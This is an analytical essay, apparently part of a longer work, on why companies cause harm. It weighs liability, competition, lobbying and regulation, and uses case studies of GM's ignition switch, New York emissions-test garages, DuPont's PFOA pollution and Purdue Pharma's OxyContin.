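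Better evidence that personal liability affects risk comes from the nineteenth century. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England bankers who could lose their own property if their banks failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors if the couple married after the laws passed. Banks run by men with this protection, who had less to lose, borrowed more and had larger losses in the depression of the 1870s. The New England bankers stood to lose far more of their wealth than a modern manager usually does, so a fine like Abarca's might have much less effect.

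Liability can also leave a company with worse information. The GM employees who avoided taking notes were trying to protect the company from lawsuits, and managers who fear for their own savings may be even more careful about what they write down. The British rule reduces this danger by basing liability on what a manager should have done to find out, but it also rewards managers for producing paperwork that shows they asked.

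### The people who knew

Blaming a company's structure for harm can give the people in it an excuse. GM said that Valukas had found no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for lower costs, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. But Valukas worked for GM's board, and his firm had long represented the company. Fifteen people lost their jobs, and GM disciplined five others.

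The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a defence against criminal charges. It objected that he had left out material showing that senior managers regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. The group's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that GM had once lost a court case over whether stalling was such a defect. It also notes that GM had sent the regulator 2,004 claims of death or injury involving the recalled cars, though many may have had nothing to do with the switch. Lawyers for one victim's family said GM's documents showed a cover-up, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue*.

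In 2015 GM admitted to US prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from its regulator, and agreed to pay $900 million. Prosecutors charged no individual. Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of Wells Fargo's branch business, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received probation.

Pettit later argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that people should hold a company responsible as well as its members. Otherwise, when each person did only a small part of the harm, the total blame may be too little. This does not mean that members should be blamed less because the company is blamed too.

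How much a company's structure excuses someone depends on what they knew and could have done. An engineer who studied the stalling Cobalts in 2005 without knowing about the airbags can fairly blame how GM divided its work, although Valukas thought he should have understood the car better. By 2011, GM's staff knew that airbags were repeatedly failing and that the switch might be the cause, and outside lawyers had warned that a jury might punish the company for waiting so long. GM still took more than two years to issue the recall. Anyone who read the lawyers' warning and let the investigation drag on had much less of an excuse, even if they never wanted anyone to die.

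## What competition does to a company that holds back

The fourth premise of the argument is that competition drives out companies that give up profit to avoid doing harm. Even when a company's managers know about a danger and want to remove it, and its owners agree, the company may not be able to afford to.

### Copying and selection

Competition can make precautions less common through copying or selection. Copying happens when a manager sees a rival save money by dropping a precaution and drops it too, for fear of losing customers. Selection happens when he keeps the precaution and his company shrinks or closes while the rival grows.

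In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian described a kind of selection in which firms survive if their methods cover their costs, whether their managers calculated, copied or guessed. Economists usually assumed that firms maximise profit. Managers rarely know enough to do so, but Alchian thought this mattered less than it seemed. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone who knew which road it was could predict where people would still be driving later, without knowing their reasons.

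In Alchian's account, firms have to make a profit to survive, but not the largest possible profit. A company with money to spare can therefore avoid doing harm even when that raises its costs. Suppose a factory makes a product for 20 a unit, and a precaution that protects the people living nearby would add 3. If the product sells for 28, the factory can take the precaution and still earn 5 a unit. If rivals have pushed the price down to 22, a factory that takes the precaution loses 1 on every unit, so its owners must drop the precaution or close.

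Careful firms may lose market share even where profit margins are high. Suppose careful and careless firms start with half the market each and reinvest their profits in expansion, so that the careful ones grow by 5 percent a year and the careless ones by 8 percent. After 25 years, the careful firms have only a third of the market, though none has closed or changed its policy. This kind of selection can happen without anyone intending it, so it could also act on software, such as language models trained to win customers.

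One condition of the argument is that buyers cannot see the precaution or do not value it. If enough of them would pay 3 more for a product made safely, the careful factory could charge 25 and keep its margin of 2, much as sellers of fair trade coffee do.

The harm must also fall on other people. If a careless factory with costs of 20 a unit had to pay its neighbours an average of 4 a unit in damages, its total costs would be 24, and competition would favour a careful factory with costs of 23. But if the careless factory had so few assets that the neighbours could collect only 1 a unit, its total would be 21 and it could undercut the careful one. So where firms are judgment-proof, competition can favour the ones that leave the most harm uncompensated.

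Finally, there must be no effective rule that makes every firm take the precaution.

### Shleifer on greed and competition

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition helps to explain the spread of five practices that people often blame on greed: child labour, bribery, very high executive pay, misleading accounts and commercial ventures by universities. If one factory cuts its prices by hiring children, others must follow or go out of business. He does not claim that all five are harmful, and notes that for some poor families the alternative to child labour is hunger.

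Shleifer assumes that a factory's proprietor cares about behaving ethically, but that ethical behaviour is a "normal good", something people buy more of as their incomes rise. Competition can then change his behaviour long before it threatens to close him down. With a margin of 8, he may gladly spend 3 on protecting the neighbours. If competition cuts the margin to 4, he could still spend the 3 and earn 1, but he may feel he can no longer afford to be so generous.

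Bribery illustrates which kinds of misconduct competition encourages. Suppose an importer owes £10,000 in customs duty and an official offers not to collect it in return for £3,000. The importer saves £7,000 and can cut his prices, which puts pressure on his rivals to bribe the official too. Neither the importer nor the official has any reason to tell the police. If the official instead demands £3,000 for a permit the importer is already entitled to, the bribe raises the importer's costs, so he has good reason to complain. Shleifer expects competition between firms to spread bribes that lower their costs, but not bribes that raise them.

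Companies also compete for investors. During the technology bubble of the late 1990s, a company that exaggerated its profits could raise money cheaply and use its overpriced shares to buy other companies. An honest company with a lower share price risked being bought by one that exaggerated. Hart and Zingales's clean company has the same problem. In both cases, a takeover punishes managers for something many of their shareholders may have approved of.

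Shleifer doubts that appeals to conscience will do much where competition is strong. Protesters could persuade Nike not to use child labour because its famous name lets it charge more than its costs require, but a subcontractor that makes unbranded shoes has no such margin. He does not expect customers to support a subcontractor that refuses to use child labour either, because most of them want cheap shoes and do not care who makes them. He also doubts that regulation will help much, especially where governments are too weak to enforce it.

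Yet he concludes that competition probably improves conduct in the long run. It drives innovation and growth, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behaviour, both as customers and through government. He also cites the economist Benjamin Friedman, whose work suggests that people's moral views become less tribal as they grow richer.

This is a reasonable account of why rich countries have mostly stopped sending children to work in factories. But it describes whole societies over decades, and a factory with a margin of 2 has to set its prices this year. Much of the improvement also comes through laws that richer voters demand and can afford to enforce, so Shleifer is partly predicting that governments will restrain competition.

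### Emissions tests in New York

Some of the best evidence from real businesses comes from garages that test car exhausts. New York State licenses private garages to run these tests and fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when researchers studied them. Because the garages cannot compete on price, they may try to attract customers with a more lenient test, which lets polluting cars pass and leaves other people breathing the fumes.

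Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They found that owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the following year. A garage that failed cars could lose a lot of repair work, since servicing and repairs on one popular car cost over $2,200 a year.

The garages had an average of 1.6 rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. About 7 percent of cars failed, so an extra rival meant that roughly one more car passed for every 100 that should have failed.

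Several comparisons suggest that competition caused this. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Rivals also did not affect the results for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The rules for older cars were also easier to cheat. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer before the test, but this resets some of the computer's internal checks. Cars built between 1996 and 2000 could take the test with two checks incomplete, while newer cars were allowed only one. The link between competition and pass rates appeared in the older cars but was almost absent in the newer ones.

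New garages lowered their standards in response to nearby rivals about four times as much as established ones did. With no rivals nearby, they were slightly stricter than other garages. They had little money to spare, since 40 percent of them stopped testing within a year. This fits Shleifer's account, although the new garages seem to have led the decline in standards instead of copying established ones.

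Each rival has a small effect. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 percent of the cars that should have failed, so most of the cheating may have other causes. But counting only rivals within 0.2 miles could understate the effect of competition, because drivers can easily go further. Garages might also compete less on leniency if they could compete on price.

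A mechanic who erases fault codes so that a car passes inspection knows he is cheating, so the harm is not an innocent accident. But most inspectors are paid by the hour and personally gain little when a car passes. Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rates of their new garage, which suggests that the garage influences those rates more than the inspector's conscience does.

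Carmakers may face similar pressure. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared cars' actual emissions with the standards they had to meet. The study found more cheating where competition was fiercer, measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models buyers could choose instead.

### Do markets make people less moral?

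In *Morals and Markets* (2013), an earlier study in the Bonn series of mouse experiments, Armin Falk and Nora Szech drew a stronger conclusion, that markets erode moral values. As in the later experiment with groups of eight, 46 percent of people deciding alone accepted €10 and let a mouse die. Other participants bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20. If they agreed, they took the money and the mouse died. Of the sellers, 72 percent were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less.

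In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk explains that people in a market can tell themselves that if they do not buy or sell, someone else will. Szech adds that people made similar decisions alone and in markets when the goods had no moral importance, as one would expect if they were looking for an excuse.

But the sellers had bargained for ten rounds, while the people deciding alone had chosen only once. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. They offered participants in Zurich up to 20 Swiss francs, but anyone who took the money prevented a donation of 60 francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many were willing to prevent the donation for 10 francs or less.

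| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in pairs | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Almost all of the market's apparent harm disappears among people who played the same number of rounds, and what remains could easily be chance. Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left figure with the bottom right, where the number of rounds also differs. The ten-round figures are higher partly because they use the lowest price each person accepted in any round, and many people were generous in some rounds and selfish in others.

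Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that Falk and Szech had their market and non-market labels the wrong way round, because shoppers seldom haggle and usually decide whether to pay a fixed price, as the people deciding alone did. Breyer and Weimann also point out that about the same share of mice died in both cases, 45.9 percent when people decided alone and 47.7 percent when they bargained.

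Falk and Szech argued that they would have expected far fewer mice to die in the bargaining, because two people had to agree. If each had a 45.9 percent chance of being willing, both would be willing only 21 percent of the time. Breyer and Weimann reply that a deal is possible whenever the lowest prices the two people would accept add up to €20 or less, so someone who would accept €5 can trade with someone who wants €15.

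These criticisms seriously weaken the claim about bargaining in pairs. They have less bearing on competition, because a pair splitting €20 has no rival to undercut it. Falk and Szech also ran a market with several buyers and sellers, in which more mice died, and Bartling and colleagues did not repeat that version.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), a much larger and more recent project, Huber, Dreber and colleagues invited research teams to design online experiments, each comparing people who competed with people who did not. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs, 45 of which became working experiments, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could earn a bonus by reporting more than a rival. In another, some people first competed for a £10 prize, and then everyone decided how much of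 50p to give to charity.

On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, by about 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average person who had competed would behave better than about 47 percent of those who had not, instead of 50 percent. Four of the 45 designs produced clear evidence of harm, and one produced clear evidence of improvement. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no reliable effect when combined.

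Results varied far more between experimental designs than chance would explain, so no single experiment should count for much. That includes the mouse experiment and one team's finding, reported by The Conversation (2023), that competition made only the losers more dishonest. The team had not planned that comparison in advance, and nobody had yet repeated it. The finding is worth testing further because a company with a shrinking margin is in a sense losing.

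The small average effect is good evidence that competing does not make people much less moral. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the participants were strangers playing for small sums and none of them risked bankruptcy. Selection can also work without changing anyone's morals, since a decent factory owner may close and lose his customers to someone who never cared about the neighbours. The experiments were not designed to detect selection, so they neither support nor refute that part of the argument.

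### What else competition removes

Suppose an employer refuses to hire people of a certain race and so pays 3 more a unit for labour. With a margin of 2, he has to stop discriminating or close, just as the careful factory had to drop its precaution. The economist Gary Becker analysed this in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), and Shleifer notes that his own argument is closely related to Becker's. Competition removes whatever costs money and brings in none, including wasted fuel, idle managers and lazy habits. But discrimination might be profitable in a trade where buyers share the employer's prejudice.

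Competition also helps people who can take their business elsewhere. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning will lose them to other restaurants if they find out what made them ill. The neighbours of a chemical works buy nothing from it, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. At the New York garages, the customers were the ones asking for leniency.

Monopolies can do just as much harm. A company with a margin of 8 can afford the precaution, but it still makes 3 more per unit by leaving it out. If its managers believe the owners want only profit, they will probably leave it out. The Soviet Union's state-owned nickel works at Norilsk did not have to compete for customers, yet it was among the world's largest sources of sulphur dioxide. Bennett and colleagues also cite research that links a lack of competition to corruption, discrimination, higher prices and slower innovation.

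Some economists doubt that more competition makes conduct worse. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) built a model in which intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences. In support of this view, a firm earning 2 a unit gains less from each customer it wins by cheating than a firm earning 8. But they also find that intense competition may lower the standards of non-profits and highly ethical suppliers, who have the most to give up.

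In another model, by the economist Thanassoulis, markets with many small firms resist misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. For example, the only baker in town who makes rye bread can keep some of his profit margin, which makes it easier for him to stay honest.

The fourth premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that competition limits what a company can spend on protecting people who are not its customers. This limit matters most when margins are thin and the company would protect those people if it could. It makes little difference when the owners or managers would not have protected them anyway.

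### Rules for every rival

If a law makes every factory take the precaution, each one's costs rise from 20 to 23. The price should eventually rise from 22 to about 25, which restores the margin of 2. Buyers probably buy a little less at the higher price, and the careful factory no longer has to compete with a careless one.

A manager can honestly campaign for a law that requires a precaution he does not take himself, because taking it alone costs money and changes almost nothing. For the same reason, Hart and Zingales's shareholder votes for a clean process but sells her shares to a polluter. Some AI developers make a similar case for rules that would slow the race between them.

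Companies could try to agree on the precaution, but a deal that raises everyone's prices can look like a cartel. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected when supermarkets and poultry producers planned to replace the cheapest chicken with meat from birds kept in better conditions. It thought shoppers would lose more from the higher price than they would gain from the chickens' improved welfare. Each member of a private agreement is also tempted to cheat, and a newcomer can refuse to join.

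A law has to reach all the competitors too. If foreign factories can sell the product for 22 without taking the precaution, a national rule may move the pollution abroad instead of preventing it. The law also needs enforcement. New York already banned garages from passing dirty cars, and in 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Competition still encouraged garages to cheat where cheating was easy. The tighter limit on incomplete checks seems to have done more than the audits and penalties to stop it, because it gave mechanics less room to help their customers.

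Companies also try to influence the rules. Friedman told executives to make as much money as they could within the law, but they can spend some of that money on changing the law. By the same reasoning, a manager who serves only the shareholders should try to change a law whenever doing so brings in more than it costs. He can do this without wanting anyone to suffer, and may sincerely believe that the law is unnecessary.

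Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often win contests over regulation. Suppose a rule would cost five companies £2 million a year each and save a million residents £30 a year each. It would save £30 million a year in total and cost £10 million. Each company has good reason to pay for a lobbyist to oppose the rule, and five companies can easily agree to share the bill. Few residents will spend an afternoon campaigning to save £30 a year, particularly if they expect others to do it.

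Competition makes an exemption from the rule even more valuable to a company than blocking the rule. If one factory persuades the government to excuse it from the precaution, it saves 3 a unit while its rivals have to pay. It can then undercut them, as it could before the rule existed, but now with official approval.

Some companies lobby for stricter rules instead. Suppose the precaution costs a modern factory 1 per unit and its rivals 3. If a rule requires it and the price rises by 3, the modern factory gains 2 on every unit. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called the alliance between those who profit from a rule and those who support it on moral grounds "bootleggers and Baptists", because illegal sellers of alcohol gained from the Sunday closing laws that preachers supported. The neighbours may gain too, but the modern factory will prefer a law that requires its own type of equipment,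 even if something cheaper would protect them equally well.

To judge these claims, legislators need to know what a precaution costs, and often only the companies that would have to pay for it can tell them. Those companies may overestimate the cost without lying, because their engineers have never had a reason to make the precaution cheap.

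## DuPont and Purdue Pharma: two cases that test the explanation

If only a company knows what a precaution would cost, outsiders can rarely tell why the company didn't take it. Lawsuits sometimes make internal documents public, and the lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont and the drug company Purdue Pharma revealed a good deal about what people knew and who gained. DuPont had a great many shareholders, and nothing in its documents suggests that anyone there wanted to poison the neighbours. Purdue belonged to one family, whose members sat on its board. If a company's structure can cause harm that nobody intends, DuPont should fit that explanation much better than Purdue.

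### What DuPont knew

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA does not break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont piped it into the Ohio River, released it through chimneys, and trucked it to landfills, from which it leached into wells. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it.

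In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used thousands of internal documents to reconstruct what DuPont knew at the time. Zingales also worked with Hart on shareholder votes.

| Date | What DuPont learned about PFOA |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | It enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits |
| 1970 | It was highly toxic when inhaled |
| 1978 | Workers at the plant had raised liver enzymes |
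| 1979 | It caused eye ulcers in rats and killed dogs |
| 1981 | Rats exposed to it in pregnancy had deformed foetuses |
| 1984 | It had reached the tap water of nearby communities |
| 1988 | It caused cancer in animals |

The 1981 finding came from 3M, which supplied the chemical. DuPont then checked the babies of seven pregnant employees who had worked with PFOA, and two had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove much, but the rate was above the one in five that DuPont considered alarming under its own guidelines. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

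In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from their homes and public places. The samples contained PFOA, and in May the heads of nine business units met at headquarters with the chief toxicologist and other scientific and legal staff. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but build an incinerator to reduce emissions, or change nothing. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they feared that stopping would hurt a very profitable business. They kept using PFOA without building the incinerator, and DuPont more than doubled production.

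The health effects became much clearer in 2012, when an independent science panel linked PFOA to high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. About 70,000 people had drunk the contaminated water, and 3,500 of them had been diagnosed with one of these conditions, though some would have fallen ill anyway.

### The price of an incinerator

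DuPont expected the incinerator to cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put the total at $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only the cost of treatment and early death from the six conditions on the panel's list among the 70,000 people nearest the plant. They leave out environmental damage.

The comparison assumes that the incinerator would have prevented all the harm, although some PFOA was already in the ground. The incinerator would still have been worth its cost if it had prevented only about a twentieth of the harm.

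DuPont thought that stopping production would put $100 million to $200 million a year in profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales value that profit at between $760 million and $1.5 billion in 1984, which is more than their deliberately low estimate of the harm. The decision not to build the incinerator is therefore harder to defend than the decision to continue production, because with an incinerator DuPont could have spared the neighbours and kept nearly all of the profit.

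The calculation was different for DuPont's owners, because the company would pay for the harm only if someone found out, and then only years later. In 1984 safe government debt paid 9.8 percent a year, so $1 invested at that rate would have grown to about $22 by 2017. The table applies the same rate to DuPont's main payments, in millions of dollars.

| Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|
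| 2005: settlement with people who drank the water, including a health study and medical monitoring | 457 | 64 |
| 2005: settlement with the EPA for failing to disclose information | 16.5 | 2 |
| 2017: settlement of about 3,500 personal claims | 670 | 31 |

The payments come to over $1.1 billion, but were worth only about $100 million in 1984. If π is the chance that outsiders would discover the pollution and make DuPont pay, the incinerator was worth buying for the shareholders only if

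π × 100 > 18.8,

so π had to exceed about 19 percent. If the same payments had fallen due ten years sooner, they would have been worth about $255 million, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at any chance above 7.4 percent.

### Whether DuPont could expect to escape

Nobody recorded the executives' estimate of π. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been below 19 percent. Their best evidence comes from a 1991 amnesty, in which the EPA let chemical companies report risks late without the full penalty. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, so they had evidently been withholding a great deal.

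They also attribute DuPont's exposure partly to luck. The first people to sue were the Tennants, farmers whose cattle died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill. Through a family connection they found Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and so knew how to read their files. DuPont's staff had written unguarded emails without realising that the company's servers kept them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which made the health study possible. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time.

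That calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any outcome looks unlikely once someone lists enough of the events that led to it. DuPont's conduct might also have come to light in other ways. For example, an employee of 3M reported concerns to the regulator, and 3M then announced that it would stop making PFOA. With less luck, the victims might still have won a smaller settlement.

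It is also unclear how large a liability the executives foresaw. Shapira and Zingales report that people at DuPont called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", but they date the remark to the 1980s in one passage and the early 1990s in another. If the later date is right, the remark is weak evidence of what the people at the 1984 meeting expected to pay. A manager who expected a smaller bill had even less reason to buy the incinerator. But the uncertain date makes it harder to say that the managers knowingly accepted a huge liability.

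The memo of the meeting recorded a "consensus" that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, and left out important facts about the chemical. Shapira and Zingales accept that the papers contain no clear evidence that senior people consciously decided to hurt anyone, but they find a habit of avoiding finding out whether the chemical was harmful. In 1991, when DuPont's scientists asked for money to study exposure further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

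So a manager who cared only about the shareholders' money could have refused the incinerator knowing the consequences. The documents do not show whether anyone at DuPont actually did this calculation.

### Why courts, regulators and reputation failed

A company that expects to pay only if its secret gets out has a reason to keep it. DuPont gave staff workshops on what not to write down about PFOA. When it circulated a memo on the chemical's effects in 1994, it numbered the copies and had the recipients return them for shredding. Victims cannot sue over a substance they have never heard of, and those who do find out often accept a larger settlement in return for silence. Bilott's salary from a large firm helped him keep going for almost twenty years, whereas a lawyer financing the case himself might well have settled early.

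The regulators depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, let companies keep using existing chemicals unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. A company had to report such evidence, but it could usually tell itself that the risk was not yet "substantial". DuPont also used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports harder to connect.

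DuPont had set its own safety limit for drinking water at 1 part per billion. After the Tennants sued, a team that DuPont and the state regulator had jointly appointed raised the limit to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed an agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm that DuPont hired to carry it out. This need not have been corrupt, since DuPont was almost the only large employer in that part of West Virginia that a chemist would want to work for next.

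DuPont's importance to the town also protected its reputation. People walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in, and a neighbour rang the teacher who led the lawsuit over drinking water to ask who would support his family if he lost his job. Local newspapers relied on DuPont's advertising. National reporters paid attention mainly when they had court documents they could safely quote.

The threat to individual careers was even weaker. Shapira and Zingales traced the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984 and found that 19 had retired or died before the press took a serious interest in 2003. They found no coverage linking the business executives involved in the 1984 decision to the pollution. Chad Holliday, who ran DuPont for most of the 2000s, wrote a book on sustainable development and later chaired the boards of Bank of America and Shell.

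Larger fines might make such secrecy worse, since they would give a company more reason to hide its pollution. Shapira and Zingales would rather give employees who report pollution a share of the penalty, as US law already does for fraud against the government. They also want courts to be readier to add compound interest to damages. If DuPont had owed interest at 9.8 percent from 1984, it would have gained nothing by waiting.

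### The Chemours spin-off

In July 2015, a few months before DuPont lost the first of the personal injury trials, it moved the business that had used PFOA into a new company, Chemours, and gave the shares to its own shareholders. Chemours took on the liabilities for PFOA and paid DuPont a dividend of about $3.9 billion, mostly with borrowed money. Shapira and Zingales do not claim that the lawsuits were the main reason for the split. The judge had warned that the split might not protect DuPont, and in 2017 the two companies each paid half of the $670 million settlement. But the split let DuPont tell reporters that PFOA was a matter for Chemours.

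Chemours sued DuPont in 2019, alleging that DuPont had put the highest realistic cost of the personal injury cases at $128 million, less than a fifth of what they settled for. DuPont invoked a clause in the separation agreement that sent disputes to private arbitration. The Delaware courts upheld the clause, so no court decided whether DuPont had given Chemours debts it could not pay. In January 2021 the companies agreed to share up to $4 billion of future costs. Chemours would pay half, and DuPont and Corteva, a farm-supplies company that had also come out of the old DuPont, would pay the rest.

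The three companies agreed in 2023 to pay $1.185 billion to American public water systems. In August 2025 they agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years and to fund clean-up work. These settlements also cover other chemicals and many places far from Washington Works. Even if all of this money counted against the 1984 decision, it would add only about $50 million to the cost discounted to 1984, because the payments came decades later. That would lower the break-even chance from 19 percent to about 13 percent. By the 2020s, many of the people who had profited from Teflon in 1984 had sold their shares or died, and later shareholders bore the cost.

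### Purdue Pharma

Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. The Sackler family "owned and controlled" the company (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Harrington v. Purdue Pharma L.P*, 2024). A Purdue company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction, and Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three federal crimes in 2020.

The US Justice Department also accused family members on the board of approving a 2013 sales plan that sent Purdue's representatives more often to the doctors who already prescribed the most OxyContin. The family paid $225 million to settle these claims and denied wrongdoing. After the Supreme Court's ruling in 2024, they complained of "profound misrepresentations" about their role and said they would win any future lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Ends OxyContin Settlement, Cracking Sackler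 Shield* (2024).

As lawsuits over OxyContin increased, the Sacklers realised they might be sued too, and began what Faegre Drinker and the Supreme Court both call a "milking" program. By the Court's account, they took about $11 billion out of Purdue over a decade, roughly three-quarters of its assets, though some of this went on taxes. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of lawsuits.

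Limited liability protected the Sacklers from Purdue's debts as shareholders, but it does not cover what they did themselves as directors, which was the subject of many of the claims. They therefore sought protection through Purdue's bankruptcy, offering to give up the company and pay up to $6 billion in exchange for immunity from opioid lawsuits, even those by victims who had not agreed to the deal. A federal appeals court approved the plan in May 2023. It reasoned that the claims against the company and its owners were too closely linked to separate, and that lawsuits against the family would undermine the settlement, as Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Blocks Purdue Pharma Bankruptcy Settlement* (2024) reports.

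Thousands of victims had voted against it. Eight states and the District of Columbia objected too, but dropped their objections when the Sacklers offered at least $1.175 billion more, according to Justia's *Sackler Family’s Controversial Opioid Deal Cannot Stand, Says Supreme Court*.

In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. It held that, without the claimants' consent, bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not themselves bankrupt. Justice Gorsuch objected that the family wanted more protection than a bankrupt person normally gets, without putting "anything close to all their assets on the table", as *Supreme Court Rejects Purdue Pharma Opioid Settlement* quotes him. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, saying the ruling took away money victims had spent years fighting for. Healio's *Supreme Court blocks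 Sackler family immunity, dismantles Purdue Pharma bankruptcy plan* (2024) quotes his warning that the victims had "no clear path forward".

After more delay, the Sacklers agreed in 2025 to pay about $6.5 billion over fifteen years, and Purdue agreed to pay about $900 million. A bankruptcy judge approved the new plan that November. The family gives up the company, and people who do not accept the deal can still sue the Sacklers.

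### The four premises in each case

The first premise, that limited liability lets owners disregard part of the harm, does not explain DuPont's refusal to buy the incinerator. DuPont was not judgment-proof, since it could easily have paid everything that the victims of Washington Works later won. A rich partnership hiding the same facts would have faced much the same liability. The owners had less at stake because DuPont might never be held liable, and would pay only years later if it was. The company form may have contributed in another way, because shareholders could sell their shares and executives could retire before the company had to pay.

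Purdue gives this premise more support. When the owners saw the claims coming, they withdrew money that might otherwise have gone to the victims, and the company kept selling OxyContin. But we can't tell from the record whether they would have sold it differently if all their property had been at stake. They also paid billions in the end, because people could sue them for their own conduct.

The evidence from DuPont gives some support to the second premise, that only the owners' wish for profit reaches the managers. The directors' bonuses depended on the company's earnings, the business heads worried about profit, and nobody asked the shareholders what they wanted. Shapira and Zingales doubt that a vote would have helped, partly because one large shareholder had too much money at stake. That is a good reason to expect a vote against stopping production, but a poor reason to expect one against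 the incinerator, which would have cost someone with a fifth of the shares less than $4 million. In Hart and Zingales's model of voting, a shareholder would have supported the incinerator if she counted just over 5% of the harm to others. Shapira and Zingales argue more convincingly that the executives would probably not have told shareholders enough to let them judge.

Purdue's owners sat on its board, so they could easily make their wishes known. If the Justice Department was right about the sales plan, Purdue is an ordinary case of owners putting profit first, and we don't need a theory about distant shareholders to explain it.

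DuPont offers mixed evidence for the third premise, that an organisation can pursue goals none of its members would choose. Its chief executive apparently did not know how dangerous the emissions were, and Bilott thought that no one person or decision was responsible for the PFOA in the water. Some employees objected, but the pollution continued. One employee later admitted that he had kept quiet to protect his pay. Yet the business heads who met in 1984 got the result they preferred, and the staff they overruled were in the room or had made their views known. Each of the business heads may have felt less responsible because they decided as a group, but the documents do not show whether this was so.

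The evidence for the explanation is stronger when it comes to how long DuPont's policy lasted. The policy continued through several changes of chief executive, and when 3M announced that it would stop supplying PFOA, DuPont began to make its own. At Purdue, the same family was in charge for most of the period, so the persistence of its policy needs no special explanation.

Neither case supports the fourth premise. DuPont's incinerator would have cost $1 million a year to run in a business that made at least $100 million, so no rival could have put the company out of business for buying one. Purdue's patents protected OxyContin from direct copies for years. The drug did compete with other painkillers, but there is little sign that Purdue would have failed if it had marketed OxyContin honestly.

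### Cases that ended badly

Much of what is known about PFOA at DuPont comes from Bilott, who spent two decades suing the company and wrote a book about it. The documents are DuPont's own, but his side chose many of the famous ones. Readers now know that people later developed cancer, which makes an uncertain warning from 1981 look clearer than it may have seemed then.

A larger problem is that people study DuPont and Purdue because the harm was terrible and the lawsuits produced documents. A company that discovered a danger in 1984 and paid for an incinerator was probably never sued, so two disasters cannot show how often companies behave like this. Shapira and Zingales don't claim otherwise. They chose DuPont because its reputation and resources made serious misconduct unlikely, so a failure there is good evidence that the usual deterrents can all fail together.

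Famous cases can also make the problem look smaller than it is. If polluters had less than a 19 percent chance of getting caught, more than four companies would have escaped for every one that was caught.

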